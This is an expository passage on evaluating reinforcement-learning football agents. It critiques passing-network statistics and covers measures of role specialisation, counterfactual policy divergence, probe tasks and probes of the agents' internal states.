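Two of the 16 statistics could hardly have shown anything. If every player makes at least one pass, a team's PageRank scores add up to the same total, so their mean stays constant. The lowest betweenness was probably 0 for every agent, which would leave its correlation undefined. The published correlation of 0 with a p-value of 0 is impossible, because a correlation of exactly 0 has a p-value of 1.

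Testing many statistics also makes chance findings likely. With 16 independent tests and no real relationships, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 56%. A Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/16 = 0.0031. Only the correlations for total shots, mean betweenness and lowest PageRank pass this threshold. Leaving out the two uninformative statistics raises it to 0.0036, but the same three pass.

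Twelve of the correlations have valid p-values below 0.05, far more than chance alone would usually produce, but they are not 12 separate findings because some of the measures overlap. The four closeness statistics come from the same set of distances, and a team with one very high betweenness score will tend to have a high betweenness mean and standard deviation. *Spatial characteristics of pitch-passing networks under four situational variables*, a study of women's international football, allows for this overlap by looking for patterns shared by several measures instead of relying on the significance of each.

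The larger problem is that the 15 agents are not independent, which a Bonferroni correction does not fix. The agent saved at 80% of training developed from the one saved at 60% and will have kept many of its habits. Any passing habit peculiar to the easy-bot setup would also correlate with skill, because that setup produced the three best agents. The published p-values match what the usual formula gives for 15 independent teams. If the agents carried only as much information as seven independent teams, the correlation of 0.72 for mean betweenness would not be significant even without the correction.

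Training time could also produce a correlation between passing and winning, even if passing does not help teams win. As an agent trains, it may learn to shoot better while its passing changes for some other reason. A stronger study would train many teams separately, keep one policy from each run, and compare policies with similar amounts of training.

The learned policy also controlled only one player at a time. It could switch between outfield players, while built-in rules moved the rest. The policy chose the passes, but the rules largely determined where the receivers stood, so the networks reflect both learned passing and hand-written movement. Scott and colleagues say this too, and describe the players as centrally controlled.

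Their explanation for the lowest PageRank is uncertain too. López Peña and Touchette published player scores for four World Cup teams. The goalkeeper had the lowest PageRank for Spain, but an outfield player did for the Netherlands, Germany and Uruguay. Clemente and colleagues (2016) found the lowest centrality in both goalkeepers and forwards in *Network structure in professional football teams*. The better agents may therefore have been bypassing a forward rather than keeping the ball away from the goalkeeper, which would be a different style of play. Identifying the player with the lowest score in each network would settle this.

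### Did better agents pass more evenly?

Scott and colleagues write that a high deviation in betweenness may indicate balanced passing and less dependence on a single player. The four-player example contradicts this, because the team that sends every pass through one player has a high deviation, while the team that shares its passes evenly has none.

The sources they cite don't support their interpretation either. López Peña and Touchette associate balanced passing with low, evenly distributed betweenness scores, and treat high, concentrated scores as a sign of dependence on a few players. Gonçalves, Coutinho and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Team Passing Networks and Player Movement Dynamics in Youth Association Football*, also link low betweenness to balanced passing. They describe low scores "spread across certain players", which a reader could mistake for a large statistical spread.

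Scott and colleagues cite a 2016 book by Clemente and co-authors for the interpretation. An earlier article by the same group, *Using Network Metrics in Soccer* (Clemente, Couceiro and colleagues, 2015), suggests the opposite. It analysed 577 attacks from five matches and found no star-shaped networks, and players had nearly the same connectivity. *Using Network Science to Analyse Football Passing Networks* (Buldú, Busquets and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, describes the 2015 article as linking highly uneven passing to subgroups that would hinder the team.

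The better agents had less balanced passing networks by the standards of these human studies. The mean, maximum and standard deviation of betweenness all rose with skill, while closeness fell. More of the shortest routes between players went through other players, and some players became more important than others.

This does not show that the agents are worse at football, because the evidence linking balance to success in human teams is weak. Gonçalves et al. studied two 50-minute youth matches. In the under-17 match, the better team had 41% lower betweenness and 9% higher closeness, but in the under-15 match the differences were unclear. Scott et al. and Gonçalves et al. both cite López Peña and Touchette as showing that winning teams have lower betweenness, but that study only compared averages from one tournament. The finalists, Spain and the Netherlands, both had a mean betweenness of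 1.9%, among the lowest of the last 16, but the other two semi-finalists, Germany and Uruguay, were among the highest, at 4.6% and 4.8%.

Those averages also depend on how much each team passed. Across the 16 teams, the correlation between passes per match and mean betweenness is about −0.75. One reason may be that a team with few passes has more weak or missing arrows, so the shortest route between two players goes through others more often. *Motif analysis and passing behavior in football passing networks* (2024) removed the weakest arrows from human passing networks and found that average betweenness rose, which gives this explanation some support.

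The same effect could have affected the agents' results, because the better agents tended to pass less. Scott and colleagues describe using equal numbers of passes when they compared agents with professionals, but not when they calculated the correlations. Fewer passes would also automatically lower closeness, which fits the negative correlations between closeness and skill.

Passing networks built from equal numbers of passes can still differ by chance. A sample of 500 passes gives each of the 110 arrows an average of only 4.5, so some arrows will have several times as many as others even if the team passes evenly. Buldú and colleagues recommend comparing networks with null models, which are artificial networks that show what to expect by chance. In the simplest version, an evaluator could distribute 500 passes at random many times, calculate the betweenness each time, and check whether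 the real team's betweenness falls outside the range. Better versions would also preserve how often each player passes and how far apart the players stand.

Centralisation is a more direct way to measure dependence on one player. *Network Characteristics of Successful Performance in Association Football*, a study of Champions League teams, defines it as

C_D = Σ_i (deg(v*) − deg(i)) / (n² − 3n + 2),

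where deg(i) is the degree centrality of player i and v* is the player with the highest value. If we take degree as the number of teammates a player exchanges passes with, the four-player hub team has a centralisation of (2 + 2 + 2)/6 = 1. The evenly connected team has a centralisation of 0. So does the circle, which is why mean betweenness is still worth reporting.

### Comparing learned teams with professionals

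Scott and colleagues compared their best and worst agents with FC Tokyo, Kashima Antlers and Yokohama F Marinos, which were then the top three teams in Japan's J1 League. The real-match data came from five matches among these teams between April and September 2019. (The number is three in the paper's text, but five in its list of results and later analysis.) They did not compare total passes or shots because the simulated and real matches had different lengths.

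For each team, Scott and colleagues sampled 500 passes, built a network from them, and repeated this 50 times. They then plotted the distributions of six network statistics and compared them by eye. The best agent was much closer to the professionals than the worst agent was on three of the statistics: the mean and standard deviation of betweenness, and the standard deviation of closeness. Mean closeness and the two PageRank statistics did not show this pattern. Scott and colleagues were surprised that even the worst agent overlapped with the professionals on PageRank and closeness measures.

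From this they concluded that an agent can learn to play in a style similar to that of real players without being programmed to. The evidence is too thin to support this conclusion, because they compared only two of the 15 agents and reported no measure of the distance between the distributions. Repeated samples from the same few matches show how much the statistics vary with the choice of passes, but not how much a team's passing changes from one match to the next. Similarity on three averages or deviations also doesn't establish that the networks are similar, since very different networks can share the same values.

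The agents' growing likeness to professional teams also makes more sense if their passing was becoming less even. An agent early in training may pass almost at random, which would spread the ball widely and keep betweenness low. Professional teams have preferred routes. *Robustness of football passing networks against continuous node and link removals* (2020), a study of 45 J League matches, found hubs in every passing network, though it drew its networks according to the positions of passes, so these hubs are not necessarily single players. The best agent may have moved closer to the professionals because it too had developed preferred routes.

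Later work involving Fujii, who co-wrote the 2021 study, is more cautious. *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations* (Fujii et al., 2023) describes agents trained in a football simulator with tracking data from professional players as examples. The paper reports a larger gap between real and simulated behaviour in football than in a simpler chasing game, and calls modelling football movements "currently challenging".

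Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* that policies learned in simulation do not necessarily reflect the decisions of real professionals. They cite three sources for this: the 2021 study, the 2023 paper and a book by Fujii. They do not test the claim with new passing networks, so it is a reason for doubt but not a refutation. The claim also concerns decisions in particular situations, which are more detailed than anything Scott and colleagues compared. Two teams could have similar passing networks and still make different choices when a defender closes in.

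Other recent claims of human-like passing rest on chosen examples. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows one attack in which the goalkeeper sends a long pass to the right-back while two teammates move closer to help. The paper presents this as evidence of coherent passing that matches human common sense. The sequence looks sensible, but one attack could be an exception. A network built from hundreds of matches would at least show how often the goalkeeper passes to the right-back, and whether the right-back then usually passes to the supporting players.

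### What a passing network leaves out

The basic network doesn't record where passes happen. Two centre-backs who exchange 20 passes near their own goal have the same arrows as two who do so near the halfway line. A team that attacks down the left and its mirror image on the right have identical means and standard deviations for all three measures. *Spatial characteristics of pitch-passing networks under four situational variables* divides the pitch into 48 zones and makes each zone a node, so its arrows show where the ball travels but not who passes it. Buldú and colleagues also describe networks in which each node combines a player with a position on the pitch. These record both who passes and where, but need far more passes.

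The location of passes matters when researchers name policies after a style of play. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) studied several football policies released by Song and colleagues in 2024, including "defensive_passer" and "flank_pass". In five self-play matches each, "defensive_passer" averaged 116 completed passes and "flank_pass" averaged 70. These counts don't show where the passes went, so an evaluator would need a map of them to see whether "flank_pass" uses the flanks.

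Summary statistics also hide which players matter. *Identification and Optimization of High-Performance Passing Networks in Football* (2025) compared two types of network. Forwards were more prominent than defenders in one type and less prominent in the other, but the same midfielder had high betweenness in both. An evaluator who reported only each team's highest betweenness could miss a shift in play from the defence to the attack.

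A network for the whole match also leaves out when each pass was made. Suppose one player passes to a second only in the first half, and the second passes to a third only after half-time. The network contains a route from the first player to the third, although the ball may never have travelled along it. As remedies, Buldú and colleagues discuss building a separate network for each attack or for each period of 5 to 15 minutes. With learned teams that pass rarely, a single period would contain too few passes, since TiZero, for example, would make about two in ten minutes of match time. But a simulator can replay the fixture hundreds of times, so an evaluator could combine the passes from the same ten minutes of every match.

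A network for one team also leaves out its opponents. If they mark a midfielder closely, that player's betweenness may fall even though the team would still prefer to pass through the midfield. Scott and colleagues' tournament largely controlled for this, because any two agents faced each other and the same 13 opponents. Their J1 League data lacked this control, because each professional team met only the other two. Buldú and colleagues suggest joining both teams' networks with arrows for lost and recovered balls, so that an evaluator can see where one team loses the ball and which opponents recover it.

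Passing networks leave out movement away from the ball. A forward who draws two defenders aside can create a goal without touching the ball, but the network credits only the players who passed. To capture such runs, Ide and colleagues used tracking data from 95 J1 League matches to estimate the value of each player's possible movements. For attackers without the ball, an earlier method rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of the situations they tested. With their own method, no movement was rated best in more than 17.63% of them. They warn that greater variety does not prove that the ratings are tactically correct, and that their description of the game lacks the detail to judge defensive positioning reliably.

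A passing network can leave out movement that matters a great deal, as it would for the charging teams that beat Google Research Football's bot. It would record the free kick after each offside and any passes that followed, but not the run upfield that caused the offside.

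## Measuring whether players take different roles

One player away from the ball may be guarding the goal while another stands idle. Before measuring whether players specialise, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a role, because researchers use the word in several senses.

Taking different roles can mean playing in different positions, such as left-back and striker, or doing different work, such as chasing the ball and tackling. It can also mean that players have different policies, so they would act differently even in the same situation. A left-back and a right-back have different positions but do similar work. A striker and a defender do different work, but one policy could control both if it makes any player near its own goal defend and any player near the other goal shoot.

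Position is easier to measure than work or policy. It can be measured from each player's average location and how far the player strays from it, while the other two need different measures.

### Sharing the work near the ball

In their 2021 humanoid study, Liu and colleagues measured how well two teammates avoided crowding the ball. They called the statistic division of labour:

D = 1 − (share of time both players are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is).

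Suppose that in a 3,000-step match, at least one of two teammates is near the ball for 2,000 steps, and both are near it for 500. Then D = 1 − 500/2,000 = 0.75. D is 0 if both are near the ball whenever either is, and 1 if they are never near it at the same time.

The denominator matters for a team that rarely gets near the ball. If at least one player is near it for 200 steps and both are near it for 100 of those, the team crowds the ball for only 3% of the match, but D is 0.5. The paper also describes the statistic in words as the proportion of steps when exactly one player is near the ball. That version would give the first team 1,500/3,000 = 0.5 and the second team 100/3,000 = 0.03, so it depends on how often a team gets near the ball as well as on crowding.

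Division of labour fell during the first day of training, while both players were learning to chase the ball. It then rose, and after six weeks it was above 0.85, which means that when at least one player was near the ball, both were there less than 15% of the time. The team still usually had someone near the ball, so the rise did not come from both players staying away from it. The other player often ran upfield before a pass. The training reward encouraged only the nearer player to run to the ball, which may explain part of the rise.

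The statistic doesn't show which player goes to the ball. It is the same whether one player does all the chasing or the two alternate every few seconds. It also needs adapting for larger teams, where two defenders closing in on a dribbler together may be good play.

### One network, several roles

The two humanoid teammates were copies of one policy, and neither observed a player number. They could still take different roles because they observed different things. A single rule, "go to the ball if you are nearer to it than your teammate", sends one player to the ball and leaves the other free. The policy also had a memory, so players whose experiences differed earlier in a match could keep behaving differently.

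Some researchers give each player its number as part of the observation. The network can then learn a different behaviour for each number, so one set of weights can contain several policies.

In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) compared shared and separate policies on a task outside football. Two identical robots, joined by a bar with an off-centre load, had to pass through a gap. The load affected the robots differently, but a shared policy could infer the difference from their observations and did as well as two separate policies. The separate policies were more robust when the researchers added random errors to the observations. A footballer that infers its role from its observations could likewise lose that role when they are unreliable.

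Separate networks do not guarantee different behaviour either. Swapping two internal units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Training can also lead separate networks to similar policies. Bettini and colleagues trained four agents with separate networks to move to assigned targets. When all four had the same target, their policies became almost identical. The teams earned the same reward whether the agents had one target or four, so the reward did not reflect how much their policies differed.

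### Distances between policies

An evaluator therefore has to compare what the policies do, not their weights. Bettini and colleagues record the observations of every player during play, then calculate what each player's policy would do in each of those situations. The distance between players i and j is

d(i, j) = (1/|O|) Σ_o W(π_i(o), π_j(o)),

where O is the set of observations and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one action distribution into the other. For an action that is a single number with a normal distribution, it is

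W = √((μ_i − μ_j)² + (σ_i − σ_j)²),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. System neural diversity, or SND, is the average distance over all pairs in a team of n players:

SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d(i, j).

Suppose the action is a sideways push. In some situation, one player's policy has a mean of 0.6 and a teammate's has a mean of −0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.8. If both standard deviations fall to 0.02, the distance is still 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common way to compare distributions, would rise from 8 to 800, even though the means have not changed.

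Google Research Football has separate actions instead of continuous pushes, so it needs a different measure of distance between players. One option is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two players' action probabilities. If one player would pass 60% of the time, dribble 30% and shoot 10%, and another would pass 20%, dribble 30% and shoot 50%, the distance is 0.4.

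SND can obscure a clear specialist because it is an average over all pairs of players. In a five-player team with four identical outfield players and a goalkeeper at a distance of 1 from each of them, four of the ten pairs differ, so SND is 0.4. A team in which every pair differs by 0.4 has the same SND but no player who stands out. In an eleven-player team with ten identical outfield players, the same goalkeeper gives an SND of only 10/55, or about 0.18. A table of the distances between all pairs is more informative, and for eleven players it has only 55 entries.

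The choice of observations can also inflate the distance. A goalkeeper may never have faced the situations that a striker meets, so its policy's response to them could be arbitrary. Bettini and colleagues use observations from real play to avoid situations that were absent from training, but a situation familiar to one player may still be new to another. Comparing players only in situations that both have met would reduce this problem, though a goalkeeper and a striker might have few such situations.

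### Stable roles and turn-taking

Two players who pass the ball back and forth do different things at every moment, but over a minute they do the same work. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, use this example to argue for measuring roles over a period. They average each player's action probabilities over a window of steps around time T:

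r_T = (1/(2n + 1)) Σ π_t, with t running from T − n to T + n.

They then compare two players' averages p and q with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p|q) + KL(q|p).

Suppose two players swap roles at every step, so that one passes with probability 0.9 and moves with probability 0.1 while the other does the reverse. The distance between their action probabilities is about 3.5 at any single step. Averaged over a window of 21 steps, each player's probabilities of passing and moving are both close to 0.5, and the distance falls below 0.01.

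Hu and colleagues' measure shows how players share the work, because it uses the actions they choose in their own situations, whereas SND compares their policies in the same situation. A striker and a defender with one shared policy could therefore be far apart on Hu and colleagues' measure and have an SND of exactly 0. An evaluator who reports only SND could miss the specialisation, and one who reports only the other measure could wrongly attribute it to different policies.

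The result depends on the length of the time window over which behaviour is compared. With a short window, turn-taking looks like specialisation, while a window covering the whole match would not show that two wingers traded sides at half-time. Hu and colleagues describe a StarCraft battle in which the units behaved differently while finding their positions, similarly while attacking one enemy, and differently again once their formation broke up. A single average for the battle would hide these changes.

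Small differences in action can also add up to large differences in position. Hu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how much two players' fields of view overlap, which suits games in which players see only their surroundings. If every player observes the whole pitch, the overlap is always complete, so comparing the areas the players occupy would be more useful. Their third measure compares the future reward that the learned value function predicts for each player. It depends on how accurately training has divided credit among teammates.

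Averaging over many matches reduces the effect of chance, but it can hide roles that change from match to match. Suppose that in every match one of two identical players stays back 90% of the time and the other 10%, and random starting positions determine which player does which. Over 100 matches, each player stays back about half the time, as if neither had a role. The evaluator should instead average the larger share from each match, which gives 90%.

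That calculation needs a comparison with chance. If two players are equally likely to make each of four tackles in a match, the busier one will make 69% of them on average. An evaluator can estimate the chance level by repeatedly assigning the recorded tackles to the players at random.

### Swapping the players

A player that always defends may do so because of its policy or because it always starts at the back. Changing where the players start can separate these explanations.

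Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this in a simple two-dimensional football game. Their five-player teams had a large, slow goalkeeper, defenders of average size and speed, and small, fast attackers. The teams trained from a formation with one player at the back and two lines of two in front. The researchers then started the players in a line, in random order.

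When the starting formation changed, players in a team with partly separate policies kept their roles. In a team with one shared policy, all the players followed the same strategy regardless of their bodies, apparently because the policy had used starting positions to tell them apart. The evidence is example matches and policy distances, but the distances cannot show the shared team's failure, because players with identical policies have a distance of 0 in any formation. Comparing tackles, positions and win rates before and after the change would measure how much the new formation hurt each team.

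If each player has a separate policy, an evaluator can also swap two players' policies and change nothing else. Suppose the player at left-back makes 70% of a team's tackles, and the evaluator swaps its policy with the striker's. The role depends on the position if the player at left-back still makes most of the tackles, and on the policy if the striker now drops back to make them. When players differ physically, as in Google Research Football, swapping policies can have a different effect from swapping starting positions.

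Swapping two copies of a shared policy changes nothing unless they have different memories or player numbers. If the policy observes player numbers, the evaluator can swap those instead. Either swap needs many matches, and a poor result immediately afterwards may only mean that the players are in unfamiliar situations.

### Whether specialised teams do better

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, encouraged players to specialise in three attacking scenarios in Google Research Football. Their method gives every player a shared estimate of each action's value plus an individual correction:

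Q_i = Q_shared + Q_own,i.

A penalty keeps the corrections small, so players differ only where it helps. An extra reward encourages players to behave in recognisably different ways. It is based on the mutual information between a player's identity and its trajectory τ, the record of what it observed and did:

I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The mutual information is 0 if the trajectory gives no clue to the player's identity. For three equally likely players it reaches its maximum, log 3, if the trajectory always identifies the player. As an evaluation measure this would be too easy to satisfy, since fixed starting places alone could identify everyone. Li and colleagues leave the starting observation out of the reward.

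Averaged over five training runs, the paper's method beat four earlier methods in all three scenarios. The paper contrasts teammates that share a network and compete for the ball with a team that divides up passing, dribbling, shooting and running off the ball. The earlier methods received player numbers, so in principle they could also have learned different roles.

These results are stronger evidence for the training method than for specialisation. Rewarding players for being different also makes them explore more during training, and exploration alone could raise the win rate. The scenarios also test only attacking. In half-pitch attacks, a team lost as soon as the ball or one of its players went back into its own half, so no player could learn to stay behind and defend.

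Bettini and colleagues provided a more direct test in December 2024 by setting the amount of diversity themselves. Their policies are the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

π_i(o) = π_shared(o) + (target SND / current SND) × π_own,i(o).

The scaling keeps SND at the chosen target throughout training. A target of 0 forces all players to have the same policy, while a higher target forces their policies to differ without specifying what any player should do. Every team trained against the same hand-written opponents, which gradually became stronger.

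In two-a-side matches without a kicking action, a target SND of 0.2 worked better than 0, 0.1 or 0.5. With a kicking action, the best target was 0.75. An SND of 0.5 can therefore be too high for one game and too low for another. The researchers attribute the higher diversity in the kicking game to its larger set of actions. Players with identical policies usually chased the ball together. In five-a-side matches without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored in nearly every match. Their average result was about 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.75 for teams with identical policies. Teams with no limit on diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn the five-a-side task.

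Some of the diverse five-a-side teams developed a goalkeeper. In one team, a player stayed near its own goal and intercepted attacks, and its policy differed much more from its teammates' policies than those differed from one another. When given a teammate's observations, this policy still tended to move the player toward that goal.

The researchers then played their best diverse team against their best team with identical policies. Both teams scored in almost every match against the hand-written opponents. Over 10,000 matches against each other, the diverse team won 50.6%, had more possession and spent more time in the opponents' half. That win rate is hard to interpret without the draw rate. With no draws, the other team won 49.4%, and the gap could be due to chance. If 20% of the matches were draws, the diverse team's expected score was 60.6%, a clear advantage. In either case, the researchers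 compared only one selected team of each kind, so the result can't show how reliably diversity helps.

Bettini and colleagues write that a goalkeeper cannot emerge in a team with identical policies, because its players must act alike in the same context. That seems too strong, since two players are rarely in the same context, and a shared policy could send whoever is nearest to their own goal back to defend. The humanoid players had identical policies and still learned not to crowd the ball. The five-a-side teams that chased the ball might also have learned to divide the work with more training or better opponents, as they trained for only 150 million steps and the humanoids trained for 80 billion. Still, the experiments suggest that forcing players to behave differently helps them find useful roles sooner.

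### When specialisation is a bad sign

These measures of specialisation can all be high even when only one player is contributing. Suppose one player in a two-player team chases every ball and takes every shot, while the other stands by a corner flag. The two never crowd the ball, so their division-of-labour score is a perfect 1. Their positions and actions are completely different, and if their policies are separate, SND may be high too.

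Listing how much of each job every player does would reveal any imbalance. The evaluator could then replace a player who does little with one that never moves and play many matches against the same opponents. If the expected score stays the same, the original player was probably adding nothing.

A player who rarely touches the ball is not necessarily idle. A goalkeeper may have few touches because the defence is good. In one of Bettini and colleagues' two-a-side teams, a player began the match by physically blocking an opponent while its teammate collected the ball. Counting touches would not capture the blocker's contribution. The tactic also depended on the simulator's rules, which did not penalise collisions, so a role that is useful in one game might only earn fouls in another.

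Even a useful specialist can make a team fragile. In Google Research Football, a red card removes a player for the rest of the match. If that player was the only one who defended, the others may keep attacking and leave nobody to defend. To test for this, an evaluator can remove each player in turn and record whether a teammate takes over that player's role.

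## Changing the situation to see what a team responds to

Suppose two defenders each kick the ball forward 100 times, and 70 of each defender's kicks reach a winger. The first defender always clears the ball up the right, where the winger is 70% of the time. The second aims at the winger and misses 30% of the time. Both have the same pass count, so statistics from ordinary play don't show which defender is aiming at the winger.

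An evaluator can test whether a defender is aiming at the winger by moving the winger. If the winger always starts on the left, the first defender completes no passes and the second still completes about 70 in 100. The winger is sometimes on the left in ordinary matches too, but other things tend to differ at those moments. For example, the winger may have moved there because opponents were crowding the right, and the defender may be avoiding those opponents rather than aiming at the winger. In a simulator, the evaluator can move one player and leave everything else as it was.

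In their 2019 MuJoCo study, Liu and colleagues altered what a player observed and calculated how its choice of action would change. They also started play from a prepared position and recorded what happened.

### Counterfactual policy divergence

The first method, counterfactual policy divergence, works as follows:

1. At one step of a match, record the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions.
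2. Replace one part of the observation, such as the teammate's position, and keep the rest.
3. Calculate the action probabilities again and measure how far they have moved.
4. Do this with 10 valid alternatives, drawn from a fixed distribution, at every step, and average the results.

A 45-second match in the 2019 game has 900 steps, so a full match gives 9,000 comparisons for each player and each part of the observation.

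The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the altered distribution over actions and Q is the original one, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)).

Suppose a player with a free teammate would pass 60% of the time, dribble 30% and shoot 10%. With the teammate moved behind a defender, it would pass 20% of the time, dribble 60% and shoot 20%. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.33. It would be 0 if moving the teammate did not change the probabilities. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.38, so an evaluator has to use the same order throughout. For the continuous actions of MuJoCo players, an integral replaces the sum.

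### What the 2019 players responded to

The ball's position affected a player's actions more than any other player's position did. Its effect peaked early in training, while the players were learning to chase the ball. The effects of teammates and opponents stayed level until about 5 billion training steps and then grew. Over the same period, the players began to spread out and run less directly at the ball.

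The teammate's position had more effect than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. Liu and colleagues infer that the players learned to use a teammate before they learned to take account of opponents, and they present the whole progression as evidence of emerging cooperation. Their description of later training is puzzling, because they say the gap between the teammate's effect and the opponents' widened as opponents became more relevant, which should have narrowed it. They also compare the teammate with only one opponent at a time, and moving both opponents together might have had a larger effect than moving the teammate.

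Part of the growth could come from the policies becoming less random. KL divergence rises when distributions narrow, even if their means stay the same distance apart, and the training reward for random behaviour fell over time in the 2019 study. Reduced randomness probably doesn't explain all of the growth, since it should have kept raising the ball's effect too.

Liu and colleagues could only use the method on policies without memory. If a policy with memory has observed the ball on the left for two seconds and the evaluator edits the current observation to put it on the right, the observation contradicts the memory, and a large change in the policy's actions might be a reaction to that contradiction. They therefore tested a version of their players without memory. This version ranked fourth by Elo in a tournament between teams from five versions of the training method, so the stronger players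 may have responded differently.

### The same measurement with humanoid players

The 2021 humanoid players had memory, so a changed situation could contradict the earlier play they remembered. Liu and colleagues avoided this by measuring divergence only at the first step of a match, with the memory in a random starting state. Their results therefore cover only opening positions and can't show, for example, whether a player responds to a teammate who began a run two seconds ago.

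After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy about 40 times as much as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. When training ended after six weeks, moving the ball had less than 5 times the effect of moving the teammate and about 10 times the effect of moving an opponent. These ratios are better evidence than the growth reported in 2019, because a general fall in randomness would raise all the divergences but leave the ratios much the same.

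The size of the response does not show whether the response was good. A player that always kicked away from its teammate, or stepped aside to avoid a collision, could have as high a divergence as one that always passed to its teammate. In the humanoid game, the policy sends instructions to a separate controller that moves the joints. The divergence compares those instructions, and two very different instructions might still produce similar movements.

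An evaluator should report which actions changed as well as how much. This is fairly easy in Google Research Football because passing is a separate action. If the probability of a pass rises when a nearby teammate becomes free and falls when a defender marks that teammate, the player is responding in a useful way. But the player may not have learned anything general about football, since a simple rule about the distance between two players could produce the same pattern.

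Some altered observations also describe situations that could not happen. The 2019 alternatives were valid in themselves, but they came from a fixed distribution that did not depend on the rest of the match, so a teammate's new position could be combined with a velocity that makes no sense there. The humanoid study reduced this problem by moving the object in the game and then computing what the player would observe, which keeps the teammate's hands, feet and pelvis together. But it placed objects anywhere on the pitch with equal probability, including places where they would rarely be in a real match, where the policy's response may be arbitrary. Drawing the new positions from similar moments in recorded matches, or moving players by only a few metres, would make the results easier to trust.

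### Probe tasks

A probe task avoids some of these difficulties because the players play from the altered situation. In the 2019 version, one player had the ball, with both opponents in front of it in the middle of the pitch and its teammate to the left or right. Liu and colleagues tested the same agent at two points in training and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps (five seconds of play). Each row of the table covers 100 episodes.

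| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

At 5 billion steps, according to the paper, the player with the ball always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. Yet it made 31 passes with the teammate on the right and none with the teammate on the left. This could happen if the player drifted right as it dribbled, because some of its loose touches would reach a teammate on that side. An evaluator who tested only the right side might have mistaken those 31 passes for teamwork.

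At 80 billion steps, passes were common on both the left and the right, so a habit of always going the same way would not explain them. When the teammate was on the left, the researchers also saw the two players exchange passes to get around the opponents, as human players often do.

The table counts events, and some episodes must contain more than one, since the second row has 121 events in 100 episodes. The 76 passes may therefore have come from fewer than 76 episodes. Any two consecutive kicks by teammates count as a pass, so recording the direction of the first kick would test more directly where the player was aiming. The table covers only one agent, so it can't show how often this training method produces players that pass.

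The 2021 humanoid study did record the direction. Its probe task lasted five seconds and began with one attacker, the passer, deep in its own half near the ball. The other attacker, the receiver, started near the halfway line on either wing with equal probability, and two defenders started in the centre. The defenders came from the study's 13 fixed evaluation teams. When the passer's first kick went forwards, the episode scored

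½ + ½ sign(v) sign(r),

where v is the ball's sideways velocity and r is the receiver's sideways position, both measured from the middle of the pitch. This gives 1 for a kick towards the receiver's side and 0 for a kick towards the other side. If a defender touched the ball first, or the passer kicked it backwards, the episode scored 0.5. A passer that always kicked to the right would average 0.5, because the receiver would be on the right only half the time.

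Early in training, the average score fell below 0.5, so the passer was more likely to kick away from its teammate than towards it. Liu and colleagues suggest that players who had not yet learned to coordinate were trying to stay out of each other's way. The passer was responding to its teammate, but not cooperating in the sense the researchers wanted.

By the end of training the score had risen to 0.6. Liu and colleagues describe this as the passer kicking to the receiver's wing 60% of the time, but because doing neither earns half a point, a passer that kicked towards the receiver in 40% of episodes, away in 20%, and did neither in 40% would also score 0.6. Either way, the preference is weak for players that had trained for six weeks, possibly because a pass was not always the best choice. An evaluator could test this by forcing the passer to kick towards the receiver in half the episodes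 and away in the other half, then comparing the goals.

### What the players' internal states reveal

A player might have learned that passing is useful even if it often fails to pass. To test this, Liu and colleagues looked at the value function, which predicts future reward. They gave the ball different starting velocities and measured the correlation between the predicted reward from scoring and whether the ball was heading for the receiver's wing.

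For both the passer and the receiver, the correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training and rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the end. The players had therefore learned to associate a ball moving towards the receiver with a better chance of scoring. The association was modest, since even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in predicted reward.

The researchers also examined the policy's internal state, the numbers its network carries from one step to the next as memory. They labelled moments from 512 matches with features such as "the teammate is the player nearest to the ball". For each feature, they trained one linear classifier to recognise it from the internal state and another to recognise it from five consecutive observations. A linear classifier can only add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold.

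The table gives some results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on moments with the feature and the accuracy on moments without it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Feature | From observations | From internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Player is nearest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Teammate is nearest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Player is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Pass of at least 10 metres | 0.78 | 0.84 |
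| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The internal state made it much easier to tell who was nearest to the ball, which a player needs to know to leave the ball to a teammate. But it was harder to tell from the internal state who had fallen over, and Liu and colleagues suggest this information may have mattered less to the player's behaviour.

Even if a classifier can tell from a policy's internal state who is nearest the ball, the policy may not use that information. Working out who is nearest means comparing distances, which a linear classifier can't do well from raw positions. A more flexible classifier might have done it from the observations alone. Even an untrained network could combine the positions in ways that help a linear classifier, so testing the classifier on one would be a useful comparison. A more direct test would be to shift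 the internal state in the direction that the classifier associates with "the teammate is nearest" and see whether the player stops running for the ball.

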